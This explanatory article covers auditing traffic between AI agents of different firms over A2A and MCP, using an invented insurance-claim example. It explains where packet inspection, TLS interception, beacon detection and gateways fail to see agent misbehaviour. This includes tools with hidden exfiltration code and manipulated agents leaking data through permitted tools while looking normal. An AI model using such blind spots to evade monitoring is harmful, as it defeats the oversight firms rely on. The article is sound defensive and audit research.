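# Auditing Messages Between AI Agents: Packet Inspection and Behavioural Logging in Multi-Vendor Systems

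## How agents from different vendors exchange messages, and what an audit must establish

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as calling tools or writing to other agents. A tool is ordinary software, such as a price database, that takes a request from an agent and returns a result. Companies now connect their agents to other companies' agents and tools, creating multi-vendor systems. More than one organisation builds or runs the cooperating agents and tools in such a system, and no organisation sees all the records. Auditing the system's messages means establishing who asked for what and what followed, either during a job or afterwards.

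In an invented car insurance claim, a customer reports a cracked front bumper, and the insurer's claims agent asks a repair-estimating agent at a second firm for a quote. The estimating agent gets the price of a bumper from a parts-price tool at a third firm, adds labour and returns a quote of €1,300, which the insurer pays. A month later, a human assessor notices that the price was for a bumper with parking sensors. The customer's car has none, and the plain part would have cost €550 less. Somebody now has to find out where the mistake was made. The insurer has a record of its own request and the finished quote, and the parts firm has a record of a price lookup by a business customer. Only the estimating firm has records that connect the two, and it may have to refund the money.

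Two open standards carry these messages. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another and receive results, and the claims agent uses it to reach the estimator. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent call tools and read data, and the estimator uses it to reach the price tool. Without these standards, the firms would have to build each connection by hand. Common protocols are meant to remove that work, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

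### Who governs the protocols, and which versions are current

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 as a neutral home for agent standards. MCP was included from the start, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation says more than 150 organisations support A2A and lists production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones.

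The current MCP specification is version 2026-07-28. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes a version 1.0.1 from May. These versions matter to an auditor because the field names changed. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that almost every guide from 2025, including Ghumare's own, now gets individual fields wrong. A2A still treats a request without a version header as version 0.3, so logs from a single week can record the same kind of event under two names, `completed` in version 0.3 and `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` in version 1.0.

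### One claim, message by message

Both protocols can use JSON-RPC for their messages. JSON is a text format of named fields, and JSON-RPC is a convention for writing requests in JSON, each with a method name, parameters and an `id` that the reply repeats. The messages below are invented and shortened, and appear in the order the claim produces them.

Before it requests any work, the insurer's software fetches the estimator's Agent Card, a file the estimating firm publishes at a fixed path on its domain.

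```json
{
  "name": "Repair estimator",
  "description": "Estimates car repair costs from a damage report.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "url": "(address of the estimator)" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "quote", "name": "Repair quote",
      "description": "Returns an itemised quote within minutes." }
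  ]
}
```

The protocol fixes the field names and the meaning of the capability flags. It defines three bindings, or ways of carrying A2A messages over the web, including JSON-RPC, and allows custom ones. The card's names and descriptions are free text. People at the vendor usually write that text, but a model may well read it. Ghumare notes that a routing agent uses the skills to decide whether to send work at all. The card as it stood that day is therefore part of the evidence for why the claims agent picked this estimator.

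The claims agent then sends its request.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": "a-17", "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": { "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-301",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please quote for a new front bumper. The customer is waiting, so skip the second inspection if you can." },
      { "data": { "claim": "C-8841", "car": "hatchback, 2021" } }
    ]
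  } }
}
```

A message consists of parts, and each part holds text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The method, role and identifiers are machine-readable, but all the estimator's information about what the insurer wants is in one string written by a language model. That string contains a request, a reason and something that might be an instruction or a suggestion.

Next comes the parts-price tool. Under MCP versions up to November 2025, the estimator's client had to open a session first:

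```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "initialize", "id": 1,
  "params": {
    "clientInfo": { "version": "2.1", "name": "repair-estimator" },
    "capabilities": {}, "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25" } }
```

The current version has no handshake. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and there is no longer a session number to tie a client's calls together. Servers on earlier versions still expect the handshake, so auditors will keep finding it in logs.

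The client can go straight to `tools/list`, to which the parts firm's server replies with the tools on offer.

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": { "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [ {
      "name": "part_price",
      "description": "Current list price of a car part, in euros.",
      "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
        "properties": { "part": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["part"] } } ],
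    "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "public" } }
```

The estimator's model reads the description, picks the tool and fills in the argument, and the client sends `tools/call`:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "part_price",
    "arguments": { "part": "front bumper, hatchback 2021" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
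      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "repair-estimator", "version": "2.1" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {} } } }
```

The server returns a text item that reads "Front bumper with parking sensors: EUR 940".

MCP is stricter than A2A about message format. The tool name has to match one on the list, and the arguments have to fit the schema. But this schema requires only a string, so "front bumper, hatchback 2021" is valid even though it doesn't fully describe the part. Several components could be responsible for the mistake. The claims agent's message omitted any mention of sensors, the estimator's model did not request that detail, and the tool returned the more expensive part, although Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives servers a result type, `input_required`, for requesting missing information from the client.

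Meanwhile, the estimator's server has been tracking the job as an A2A task. The finished task contains the quote as an artifact, which is A2A's word for an output.

```json
{
  "id": "task-52", "contextId": "ctx-9",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [ {
    "artifactId": "quote-1",
    "parts": [ { "text": "Replace and paint front bumper. Total EUR 1,300." } ]
  } ]
}
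```

A2A 1.0 has nine task states. A job is active when it is submitted or working, and waiting for the client when it is input-required or auth-required. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The ninth state, "unspecified", exists for technical reasons. The estimating firm's server sets the state, so "completed" means the firm has reported that it finished, which is not evidence that the quote is right. The artifact's text is again free prose, and it leaves out the parking sensors.

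The insurer receives no record of the parts lookup. This is by design, because the A2A specification makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, meaning that agents cooperate without showing each other their plans, memory or tools. Vendors have good commercial reasons to want this opacity, but it prevents the insurer from auditing the claim alone.

Two other features of A2A leave gaps in a record. The server may answer a simple request with a single message instead of creating a task, which leaves no task history. The client can also learn of the result by asking repeatedly, by holding a stream open, or by registering an address to which the estimator's server posts updates. In the last case, the estimator's server opens a new connection to send the update, so a recorder that follows only the insurer's outgoing requests will miss it.

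An agent can also be presented as a tool, so the two protocols do not firmly separate tools from agents. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, built the same group of cooperating agents twice, once on each protocol. In the MCP version, each agent was a server with one tool, and calling the tool ran the agent. This version took 1,255 lines of code and two steps per delegation, compared with 1,898 lines and six steps for A2A. They tested one narrow pattern of cooperation and do not claim that either protocol is better. Still, developers have an obvious reason to use MCP when it takes less code and fewer steps. The parts-price "tool" may then itself be an agent that consults a fourth firm, and nothing in the `tools/call` message would reveal this.

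### Where the intent went

Two earlier languages, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), from the 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, had a separate field for a message's purpose, which held a type such as ask, tell or reply. Their designers defined these types by the agents' beliefs and intentions. To "tell", for example, was to try to make the receiver believe something. According to Predoaia and colleagues, this drew criticism because nobody can inspect the beliefs of another firm's agent. Many later researchers preferred to define meaning by what outsiders can observe, such as a commitment that one agent makes and later fulfils.

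Today's protocols leave a message's intent in its prose. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists the fields of an A2A message: identifiers for the message, its context and its task, the role, the parts, metadata, extensions, and references to other tasks. None of these fields is meant to mark the text as a question, an order, an offer or a promise. The A2A specification's three layers are a data model, a set of operations and the bindings to transport formats, which makes it hard to sustain the claim in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) that A2A has a semantic layer in which agents align their intent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) is closer to the specification in observing that A2A can carry a negotiation but does not define one. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did have typed messages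 (propose, accept, reject, counter). That protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, but the types did not become fields of the A2A message.

### The four questions

An audit must establish who sent a message, what the sender requested, on whose authority, and what the message caused.

The sender's name in an MCP request is whatever the client enters in `clientInfo`, a field the specification recommends but does not require. In A2A, `ROLE_USER` means only that the message went from client to server, and the "user" here is a program at the insurer. Proof of identity has to come from outside the message body, usually from credentials sent with the web request. A2A 1.0 added signed Agent Cards, which describe the agent that takes on work. The insurer can therefore use the signature to verify the estimator, but the estimator needs another way to verify the insurer. Even a valid credential may identify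 an account that several agents share.

The auditor needs a message's exact text to establish what the sender requested, since the method name `SendMessage` is the same for requesting a quote and for cancelling the policy. The auditor also needs the input that the sending or receiving model had been given at that moment. MCP servers may change their tool lists and may show different tools to callers with different permissions, and clients may keep a copy of the list for as long as the server allows (five minutes in the example). A tool description that the auditor fetches a month later could differ from the one the estimator's model received.

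The protocols offer the least help with authority. Delegation means passing a task, and the authority to carry it out, from a person or agent to another agent. The claims agent suggested skipping the second inspection, and an audit must establish whether anyone at the insurer had allowed it to. A2A can use standard web mechanisms to check that a caller may use the estimator, but that check doesn't establish whether the caller may waive an inspection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that the parties must make additional arrangements to establish legally meaningful authority between agents, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* finds that none of A2A's four official example extensions addresses governance. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any tool call, but for the parts lookup that human would be at the estimating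 firm and would know nothing of the insurer's rules. Firms that want to establish whether an agent had authority have to keep their own delegation records.

Establishing what a message caused is mostly a matter of linking identifiers. The insurer's software generated `msg-301`. The estimator's server created `task-52` and `ctx-9`, as Google Cloud's *Task* prescribes. The estimator's MCP client numbered its price lookup 2, and the parts firm received no other identifier, so nothing in the lookup points back to the claim. Predoaia and colleagues found that neither protocol has a built-in identifier for a whole job that spans several agents, though both worked with outside logging software. The July revision of MCP does document where a request can carry the identifier of a trace, the linked set of timed records that belong to one job, but each firm has to adopt this convention. Even then, the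 identifier would establish only that the lookup belonged to the claim. To determine whether the €940 went into the €1,300, the auditor needs the estimator's own log.

### Where an answer can be observed

No firm in the example controls all of the places where evidence arises, of which there are five:

- On the network between the firms, an observer can see addresses, sizes and timing, and with deep packet inspection also the content, provided that someone has arranged to decrypt it.
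- A gateway, a server through which agent messages must pass, can check, record or refuse whole messages, and Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires web requests to name the method and the tool in headers that a gateway can read without opening the body.
- The agent's own runtime, meaning the software that runs the model's chosen steps, can log model calls, tool calls, files and messages in order, including steps that never leave the firm.
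- The model provider, often yet another company, receives the text that goes into each model call and generates the text that comes out, but does not necessarily learn what the agent's software did with it.
- Services that agents share, such as databases, file stores and the mailboxes or task queues through which agents can coordinate indirectly, can record which account wrote something and which account read it.

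## Inspecting agent traffic on the network

When the insurer's agent asks for a quote, its request crosses the network as packets, small blocks of data that each carry a source address, a destination address and a piece of the message. Deep packet inspection examines the payload (the content of the messages) as well as the addresses, sizes and timing of the traffic. Auditors have good reason to start here because a network sensor works without any change to the agents, and its record does not depend on the agents' own logs.

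### From packets to an alert

Suricata is an open-source program that companies commonly use to inspect network traffic for attacks. It captures packets, rebuilds the conversation from them, parses the protocol, and compares the result with a list of signatures.

Suricata needs a copy of the packets, which a network switch can supply through a mirror port. The copy has to cover both directions, because Suricata cannot rebuild a conversation from half of an exchange, and rules about application content then do not fire, according to Portland State University's *Suricata IDS/IPS*. The same course notes explain that network cards often fill in a packet's checksum after the point of capture, so the copies look damaged and Suricata drops them by default. An auditor who finds no trace of a request should therefore check the sensor before concluding that nobody sent one.

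Inspection tools have to rebuild the conversation because TCP, the transport protocol beneath most web traffic, cuts messages into segments at arbitrary points. Suricata's *Inspection of raw stream data* notes that 100 bytes arriving in order can be split in 2^99 ways, since each of the 99 gaps between bytes may or may not be a cut. A search for `tools/call` in single packets would miss the phrase whenever a cut fell inside it. Suricata puts the segments back in order before searching them. By default it stops reassembling after 1 MiB per stream, so two agents that keep one connection open all day may exchange messages that Suricata never inspects.

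A parser then divides the stream into requests and responses, and each of these into a method, a path, headers and a body. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) distinguishes plain pattern matching from decoders that follow the state of a protocol and can also detect malformed or out-of-order packets. This step can also have a length limit. An example configuration in Suricata's manual inspects only the first 3,072 bytes of a request body, though an administrator can remove the limit. The claims agent's request is much shorter than that, but a full damage report might exceed it.

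Signature matching comes last. A signature, or rule, is a list of conditions that must all hold. This invented one reports MCP tool calls:

```
alert http any any -> any any (msg:"MCP tool call"; http.method; content:"POST"; http.request_body; content:"tools/call"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

A sensor may have tens of thousands of rules, and checking each in full against all traffic would take too long. Suricata takes one pattern from each rule (here probably `tools/call`) and searches for all these patterns in a single pass. It checks the remaining conditions only for rules whose pattern it has found. If all of a rule's conditions hold, it writes an alert.

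On unencrypted traffic, this rule would have fired on the estimator's price lookup and on every other tool call that day, because it tests for text that the protocol requires. A narrower rule could look for one tool's name or a string from a known attack, but somebody has to know that text in advance.

### What TLS leaves visible

TLS encrypts most traffic between firms, and Suricata does not decrypt it. By default, Suricata keeps tracking an encrypted session but stops matching content. Its packet log also leaves out the encrypted data that follows the key exchange, so nobody can decrypt the session from that log later, even with the right keys.

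The addresses remain visible but may identify very little. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that AI services often share a content-delivery network with unrelated services, and that some agents reach their model through a relay with an innocuous name. The client's opening message, the ClientHello, usually contains the name of the server it is contacting, but a newer extension, Encrypted ClientHello, can hide that name.

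The ClientHello also lists the encryption options the client supports. Programs differ in what they list, and a method named JA3 turns the list into a short hash called the handshake fingerprint. Its successor, JA4+, sorts parts of the list first, which makes the fingerprint more stable. A fingerprint mostly identifies the software library that opened the connection. If a company builds its claims agent and its payroll script on the same library, they will probably have the same fingerprint.

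The sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal which agent is running and what it is doing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents and divided it into short time slices. They trained a neural network on the number of packets and the volume of data in each slice. A web search, for example, produced one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary. The model identified which of five kinds of behaviour was under way with 94.1% accuracy and distinguished between the 50 agents with an F1 of 0.866. F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a related attack in which classifiers infer the topic of a user's prompt from the packet sizes and timing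 of a streamed answer.

An auditor should not expect the same accuracy on traffic between firms. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's typical functions, because arbitrary questions often led to generic exchanges that were hard to tell apart. They also studied traffic between a person and an agent, and two agents may exchange messages with quite different timing.

Most organisations keep flow records rather than every packet. To make these records, a device groups packets that share the same addresses, ports and transport protocol, and logs their number, volume and times. According to Pekár and colleagues, this can reduce the data by orders of magnitude. They also warn that a device which samples one packet in N will exaggerate the gaps between packets and may miss short flows entirely. An agent's price lookup could be missed this way because it is a short flow.

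In the bumper claim, flow records at the estimating firm might show an incoming connection from the insurer and, two seconds later, an outgoing one to the parts firm. This timing suggests that the quote request led to the lookup, but it is very weak evidence if the estimator was handling forty claims at that moment, because the lookup could have been for another claim.

### Decrypting with an interception proxy

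An interception proxy lets the inspector read the payload by keeping a separate TLS session with each side. When the estimator's client opens a connection to the parts firm, the proxy answers instead, with a certificate in the parts firm's name that the estimating firm's certificate authority has signed. The client accepts the certificate because the estimating firm has configured it to trust that authority. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real server, decrypts messages from either side, gives the inspector a copy and encrypts each message again for its destination. Cisco's *Software Secure Firewall Threat Defense* describes the same arrangement for a firewall between client and server.

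Whoever runs the client must consent, because only they can make it trust the proxy's certificate authority. Otherwise the client rejects the proxy's certificate. The insurer therefore cannot put a proxy on the estimator's connection to the parts firm unless the estimating firm agrees to trust the insurer's authority and send its traffic through the insurer's proxy, which could also expose other customers' lookups. A firm that runs a server can inspect traffic more easily, because it holds the server's key and can decrypt requests where they arrive.

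In the bumper claim, therefore, only the estimating firm can still read both exchanges, even with decryption. Decryption also gives the proxy's operator access to customers' data, which raises privacy questions.

When an appliance decrypts traffic and passes the plain text to Suricata, it does not pass on the TLS handshake, according to Suricata's *Symantec SSL Visibility (BlueCoat)*, so a sensor on the encrypted side has to capture the client's fingerprint. In 2024, AWS's *Considerations when working with TLS inspection configurations* listed Encrypted ClientHello as unsupported and told customers to block QUIC, a newer transport protocol, if they did not want traffic to use it. The AWS firewall also closes the connection when it finds no server name in the ClientHello. Turning on inspection may therefore cause some agents' jobs to fail.

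### Existing monitoring tools and MCP traffic

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tested how common monitoring tools respond to MCP traffic. Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals to collect instructions, a pattern called beaconing. Agents send requests at machine speed, so the tools might mistake them for malware and flood analysts with false alarms. Or the tools might let everything through, including traffic from an agent that is leaking company data.

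Sohail built the test network from software containers, with a mock MCP server and a Python program that generated the requests. The program drew the gaps between requests from statistical distributions, so no language model was involved. Of the eleven traffic profiles, one imitated a person browsing the web, one harmless automated polling, and two malware. The other seven imitated MCP traffic, such as a single agent that pauses between tool calls, a group of agents that sends requests continuously, and a tool that returns very large results.

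Each profile ran under three visibility conditions:

- With opaque TLS, the sensors recorded handshakes, addresses, ports and flow statistics.
- With inspected TLS, an interception proxy decrypted the traffic, and the sensors also recorded method names and arguments, among them terminal commands, database queries and file paths.
- With cleartext, the traffic was never encrypted, which gave a baseline without any effects of encryption.

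Sohail ran every combination five times for 60 seconds each, for a total of 165 runs. Suricata used 44,236 active rules from Emerging Threats Open, a public collection. It gave no actionable alert on any MCP profile, even after decryption. The only alerts came from two MCP profiles in cleartext, and Sohail traced them to a header that the test program had left out. The reported average for those two profiles, 0.25 alerts per run, must be wrong because a whole number of alerts divided by five cannot equal 0.25, but this error does not affect the conclusion.

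The Suricata result shows that this public rule set raises no alerts on ordinary MCP traffic. A company that decrypts its agents' traffic and relies on this rule set alone should therefore expect few false alarms, but also little information about tool calls. Sohail also concludes that unauthorised tool calls or data theft over MCP would raise no alert without custom rules. This is plausible, since a harmful tool call can be well formed, but the experiment did not test it directly. The two malware profiles raised no alerts either, but Sohail defined them by their timing and mentions no malicious content that a rule could have matched.

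The other tool in the test, RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics), works from timing. It takes a log of connections and, for each pair of machines, measures how regular the gaps between connections are. One of its two measures is Bowley skewness, which uses the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3 of the gaps to capture how lopsided they are:

(Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

The other measure is the median absolute deviation, the median difference between each gap and the median gap. Gaps of 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 seconds have a skewness of 0 and a deviation of 1 second. Gaps of 5, 8, 12, 40 and 90 seconds have a skewness of 0.75 and a deviation of 7 seconds. RITA converts the measures into a score from 0 to 1, and regular connections score high. *Threat Hunting Over the Network With Zeek and RITA*, by RITA's maker, Active Countermeasures, advises analysts to prioritize connections that score above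 0.80.

RITA scored every profile 0.0 under every condition, including the two profiles that imitated malware. Those two should have served as the positive control, which a working tool ought to flag. Sohail explains that each of their runs left fewer than 12 connection records, which is below RITA's minimum, and that RITA reports 0.0 in such cases. But for the MCP profiles, Sohail treats the same score as a gap in detection and attributes it to the irregular pauses of a language model.

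The data don't support that reading. The faster malware profile sent about 600 requests in a minute but left fewer than 12 connection records, presumably because many requests shared a connection. The MCP profiles came from the same program, and Sohail gives no connection counts for them, so their scores of zero could have the same cause. One MCP profile sent its requests at regular intervals, so irregular pauses cannot explain its score.

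RITA flags beacons when it has enough data. In Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day*, it rated a test beacon with a 30-second delay and 25% random variation as Critical among roughly 100 connections. That beacon would have connected about twice in one of Sohail's 60-second runs. It is still unknown whether RITA would overlook real agents or flag them wrongly. Finding out would require recording traffic for much longer and first confirming that the simulated malware scores high.

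### Labels for agent traffic

One of the two changes Sohail proposes is a label in the TLS handshake. The ClientHello's ALPN (Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation) field lists the application protocols the client supports. A standard entry such as `mcp/1.0` or `agent/rpc` would let a company recognise agent traffic and route it to the right checks without decrypting it. Sohail also suggests standard headers for the same purpose.

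These labels would be easy to add and would help a company count its own agents. But the client declares them itself, so an agent could be at work without a label, and any program could add one. A label also does not identify the agent or the person who gave it the task. The agents an auditor most needs to find, such as one an employee installed without permission, are the least likely to have a label. MCP servers could refuse connections without one, which would make the label hard to leave out by accident, but every server operator would have to take part. Encrypted ClientHello would also hide the label from outside sensors.

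The other proposal is to give Suricata and similar programs rules that parse MCP messages, so that they can detect unusual arguments or an excessive number of remote commands. These rules work only on decrypted traffic, and a gateway can run the same kind of checks. Sohail notes that both changes depend on MCP's maintainers and the makers of inspection tools working together.

### Tools that do more than their output shows

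An MCP client receives a tool's description, the arguments it accepts and the result it returns. The protocol does not cover what the tool's code does between request and result. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that an agent called to get the local time in India. The tool returned the right time while malicious code inside it sent dozens of requests to another device on the internal network to copy that device's configuration. A log of the tool's inputs and outputs would show only a harmless question and a correct answer, but a network sensor could record the extra requests.

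ShieldNet, the detector that Yuan and colleagues built, records this kind of activity for each tool call. A program captures the raw packets while a local interception proxy decrypts web requests and responses. They block QUIC during the capture so that traffic cannot go around the proxy. ShieldNet then converts the packets into events, each with a time, a type, two endpoints and a few details, and inserts the decrypted requests and responses into the same list in order of time. An invented and simplified list for a price lookup might look like this:

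```
[01] 10:02:11  DNS query      parts firm
[02] 10:02:11  DNS answer     parts firm
[03] 10:02:12  HTTP request   parts firm, tools/call part_price
[04] 10:02:12  HTTP response  parts firm, 200 OK
[05] 10:02:13  HTTP request   unknown server, 48 kB sent
```

The price lookup does not explain the fifth event. ShieldNet passes the whole list of events as text to a small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which Yuan and colleagues trained on about 6,000 labelled examples. The model classifies the list as harmless or as one of the known attack techniques. It can also work during a job, classifying the latest 100 events after every 50 new packets.

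The test used a benchmark built from real MCP servers, which the researchers downloaded and ran themselves. A coding agent found each tool's code and inserted attack scripts without changing the tool's description or its normal results. The attacks came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The paper reports 109 servers, 984 tools and 29 techniques, which make 19,961 combinations including the harmless versions, but a table in its appendix lists 122 servers and 1,105 tools.

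On single traffic captures, ShieldNet reached an F1 of 0.995 with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The comparison below is per tool, and a tool counts as flagged if the method flags any of its captures. This raises ShieldNet's false-positive rate to 2.2%.

| Method | What it examines | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three MCP scanners | The tool before it runs | 0.9% to 12.4% | 0.029 to 0.172 |
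| GPT-4.1 | Tool inputs and outputs | 2.2% | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.3% | 0.027 |
| Suricata | Network traffic | 0.0% | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID (a machine-learning detector) | Network traffic | 100% | 0.974 |
| GPT-4.1 | Network events | 34.4% | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.2 | Network events | 26.7% | 0.838 |
| ShieldNet | Network events | 2.2% | 0.998 |

The two GPT-4.1 rows support using network evidence. The model detected almost no attacks from inputs and outputs. It detected most of them from network events, but with many false alarms. Newer models may do better at both.

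The Safe-NID row shows that F1 is not very informative here and that the false-positive rate is more useful. Safe-NID flagged every harmless tool and still had an F1 score of 0.974. A detector that flags everything can reach that score only if about 95% of the test cases are malicious, whereas in ordinary use nearly all tool calls are harmless. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, a company that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 80 false alarms a day, perhaps without any real attacks.

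ShieldNet performed well on servers and attack techniques that were absent from its training data. On the 17 categories of servers that Yuan and colleagues had held out, its F1 was 0.998 and its false-positive rate was 2.6%. On three held-out attack techniques, its F1 ranged from 0.949 to 0.982. Without decryption, the false-positive rate rose to 89.6%, because the model often misclassified harmless encrypted agent traffic as data theft.

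The near-perfect scores may be inflated. Every malicious script sent a marker, such as a ping, so that the researchers could confirm from the captured traffic that the attack had run. The paper does not say whether they removed these markers before training and testing. If they did not, the model may have learned to recognise the marker, which real malware would not send. This would also explain the high scores on unseen techniques. If the researchers retrained the model for the test without decryption, the result of that test is some evidence against this explanation, because a reliable marker should have kept false alarms low. A rerun without the markers would show whether the model relied on them. Until then, 0.995 is best treated as an upper bound.

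ShieldNet added 21.38% to the normal time of an interaction, less than any other traffic-based method in the comparison. Running GPT-4.1 on network events added about 40%. Yuan and colleagues call ShieldNet's overhead small, but it would make a ten-second job take about twelve seconds, which might matter to a company that makes thousands of tool calls a day.

For a multi-vendor audit, the more serious limit is where the tool runs. The benchmark's servers ran on machines whose traffic the researchers could capture, as a company could if it downloaded an MCP server and ran it in-house. But the parts-price tool runs at the parts firm. If its code copied claim data to another server, that traffic would leave from the parts firm's network, and a sensor at the estimating firm would record only an ordinary lookup.

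### Beyond the sensor's reach

Some agent messages never become packets. An MCP client can start a server as a second program on the same machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. A local language model also produces no outside traffic. A company's sensors do not cover a laptop on a home network.

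Even when traffic leaves the machine, a network sensor does not record which program sent it. Canale and Soulis tested detection on a Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents and their "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules that used only the pattern of programs and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector flagged none, but it needed the name of the remote service. For services behind a shared content-delivery network, Windows kept that name for only one to five minutes, so an hourly scan would often run too late to find it.

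The insurer's sensors also cannot capture traffic that stays inside a vendor's cloud, because they record only what enters and leaves it. The estimator may consist of several agents that divide the work, and the estimating firm could record the messages between them, perhaps with its cloud provider's help. If the agents coordinate through a shared file store, even a sensor inside the cloud may record little more than connections to that store, unless it can also decrypt them.

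Even a complete, decrypted record may not show the auditor that something went wrong. Sohail points out that when a manipulated agent leaks data through a tool it is allowed to use, its traffic has the same structure as that of an agent doing its job. An honest mistake is no easier to detect. In the bumper claim, the estimating firm could have stored every byte of the price lookup, and the record would contain only a valid request and a valid reply, with no malicious string for a signature to match and no unexplained connection to another server. To find the mistake, someone has to know that the customer's car has no parking sensors.

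## Checking messages at a gateway

Agent messages must pass through the gateway, so it can refuse a message before anyone acts on it. A network sensor that works from a copy of the traffic cannot do this. The gateway can also read messages without an interception proxy, because the sending agent is set up to connect to it.

Suppose the insurer runs a gateway for everything its agents send to other firms, and the claims agent sends `msg-301`, its request for a bumper quote. The gateway authenticates the sender, verifies the estimator's Agent Card, checks the message against its schema and the state of the task, applies the insurer's policy, records the result, and forwards or refuses the message. The policy step may need a language model, but ordinary code can do the rest. That code gives the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor who has the inputs can repeat a check months later.

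### The path of one request

**Sender.** The claims agent's software puts a credential in a header of the web request. This is often a bearer token, a string issued by an authorization server. The token contains the client's identity, an expiry time and the name of the server that should accept it, and the gateway checks all three. Anyone who has copied a bearer token can use it, so a valid one proves only that the sender had the claims agent's token. Mutual TLS is stronger because the client must prove that it holds a private key, which it never sends.

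Neither method necessarily identifies the person behind the request. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) describes two arrangements between firms. One firm can use a company account for all its customers, or each customer can grant the agent their own token. If the insurer uses a company account, the estimating firm can verify the insurer but not the customer.

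The gateway verifies the estimator's Agent Card before it sends anything to the address on it. The estimating firm signs the card's bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with different bytes, for instance by ordering the fields differently. Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0* gives this as the reason for converting the card to a canonical form first. The signing software leaves out the signature itself and any field that holds only a default value, unless the specification marks that field as required or optional. It then sorts the field names and removes unnecessary spaces, and the firm signs the result with its private key. The gateway repeats the conversion on the card it fetched and checks the signature with the firm's public key, a check that fails if even one word of the card has been changed.

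According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A has supported card signatures since version 0.3, released in July 2025, and version 1.0 standardised how to make and check them. They are still optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the specification recommends that clients verify a signature when there is one. The operator decides which keys to trust and what to do when a firm withdraws one. The insurer should also refuse unsigned cards from the estimator, because anyone who can alter a card can delete its signature. AG2, a framework for building agents, also checks cards from a registry or a disk cache. It accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so a firm changing keys can publish signatures from both the old and new ones.

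The signature covers the card but not the messages. The two firms could also agree to sign messages. A valid signature would then prove that the holder of the claims agent's key had sent exactly this text. The suggestion to skip the second inspection would have a valid signature, but that would not prove that the request was sensible or that a person had authorised it.

**Schema.** A schema lists the fields a message may have, their types and which of them are required. The gateway confirms that `msg-301` has an identifier, a permitted role and at least one part. It has to choose the schema by the version header, since the role `user` is valid in A2A 0.3 but not in 1.0. If the message passes, the estimator's software can parse it. But the text part may hold any string and the data part any JSON, so a wrong claim number would pass unless the two firms had agreed on a stricter schema for the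 data part.

**Task state.** `msg-301` has no task identifier, so it is a request for new work and the gateway has no earlier state to check. Suppose the claims agent sends another message the next day, naming `task-52` and asking the estimator to add a headlight. The gateway refuses the message because `task-52` has completed, and completed tasks can't receive further messages. The claims agent has to start a new task.

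For this check, the gateway needs a current copy of each task's state. It can copy the state from replies that pass through it. However, the estimator's server may post updates over a separate connection, and those reach the gateway only if the insurer has registered an address behind it. The state can also change while a message is on its way, so the estimator's server has to repeat the check.

MCP's July revision removed sessions. A server that needs to connect several calls now gives the client an identifier, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument, according to Model Context Protocol. A gateway can validate each call separately, but to link the calls it must be configured to recognise that argument.

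**Policy** means the insurer's own rules. For example, claims agents may contact only approved repair firms, may send at most 100 requests an hour, and may not include bank details in a quote request. Code can check the first two rules using the sender, the address and a counter, and can check the third if bank details have their own field.

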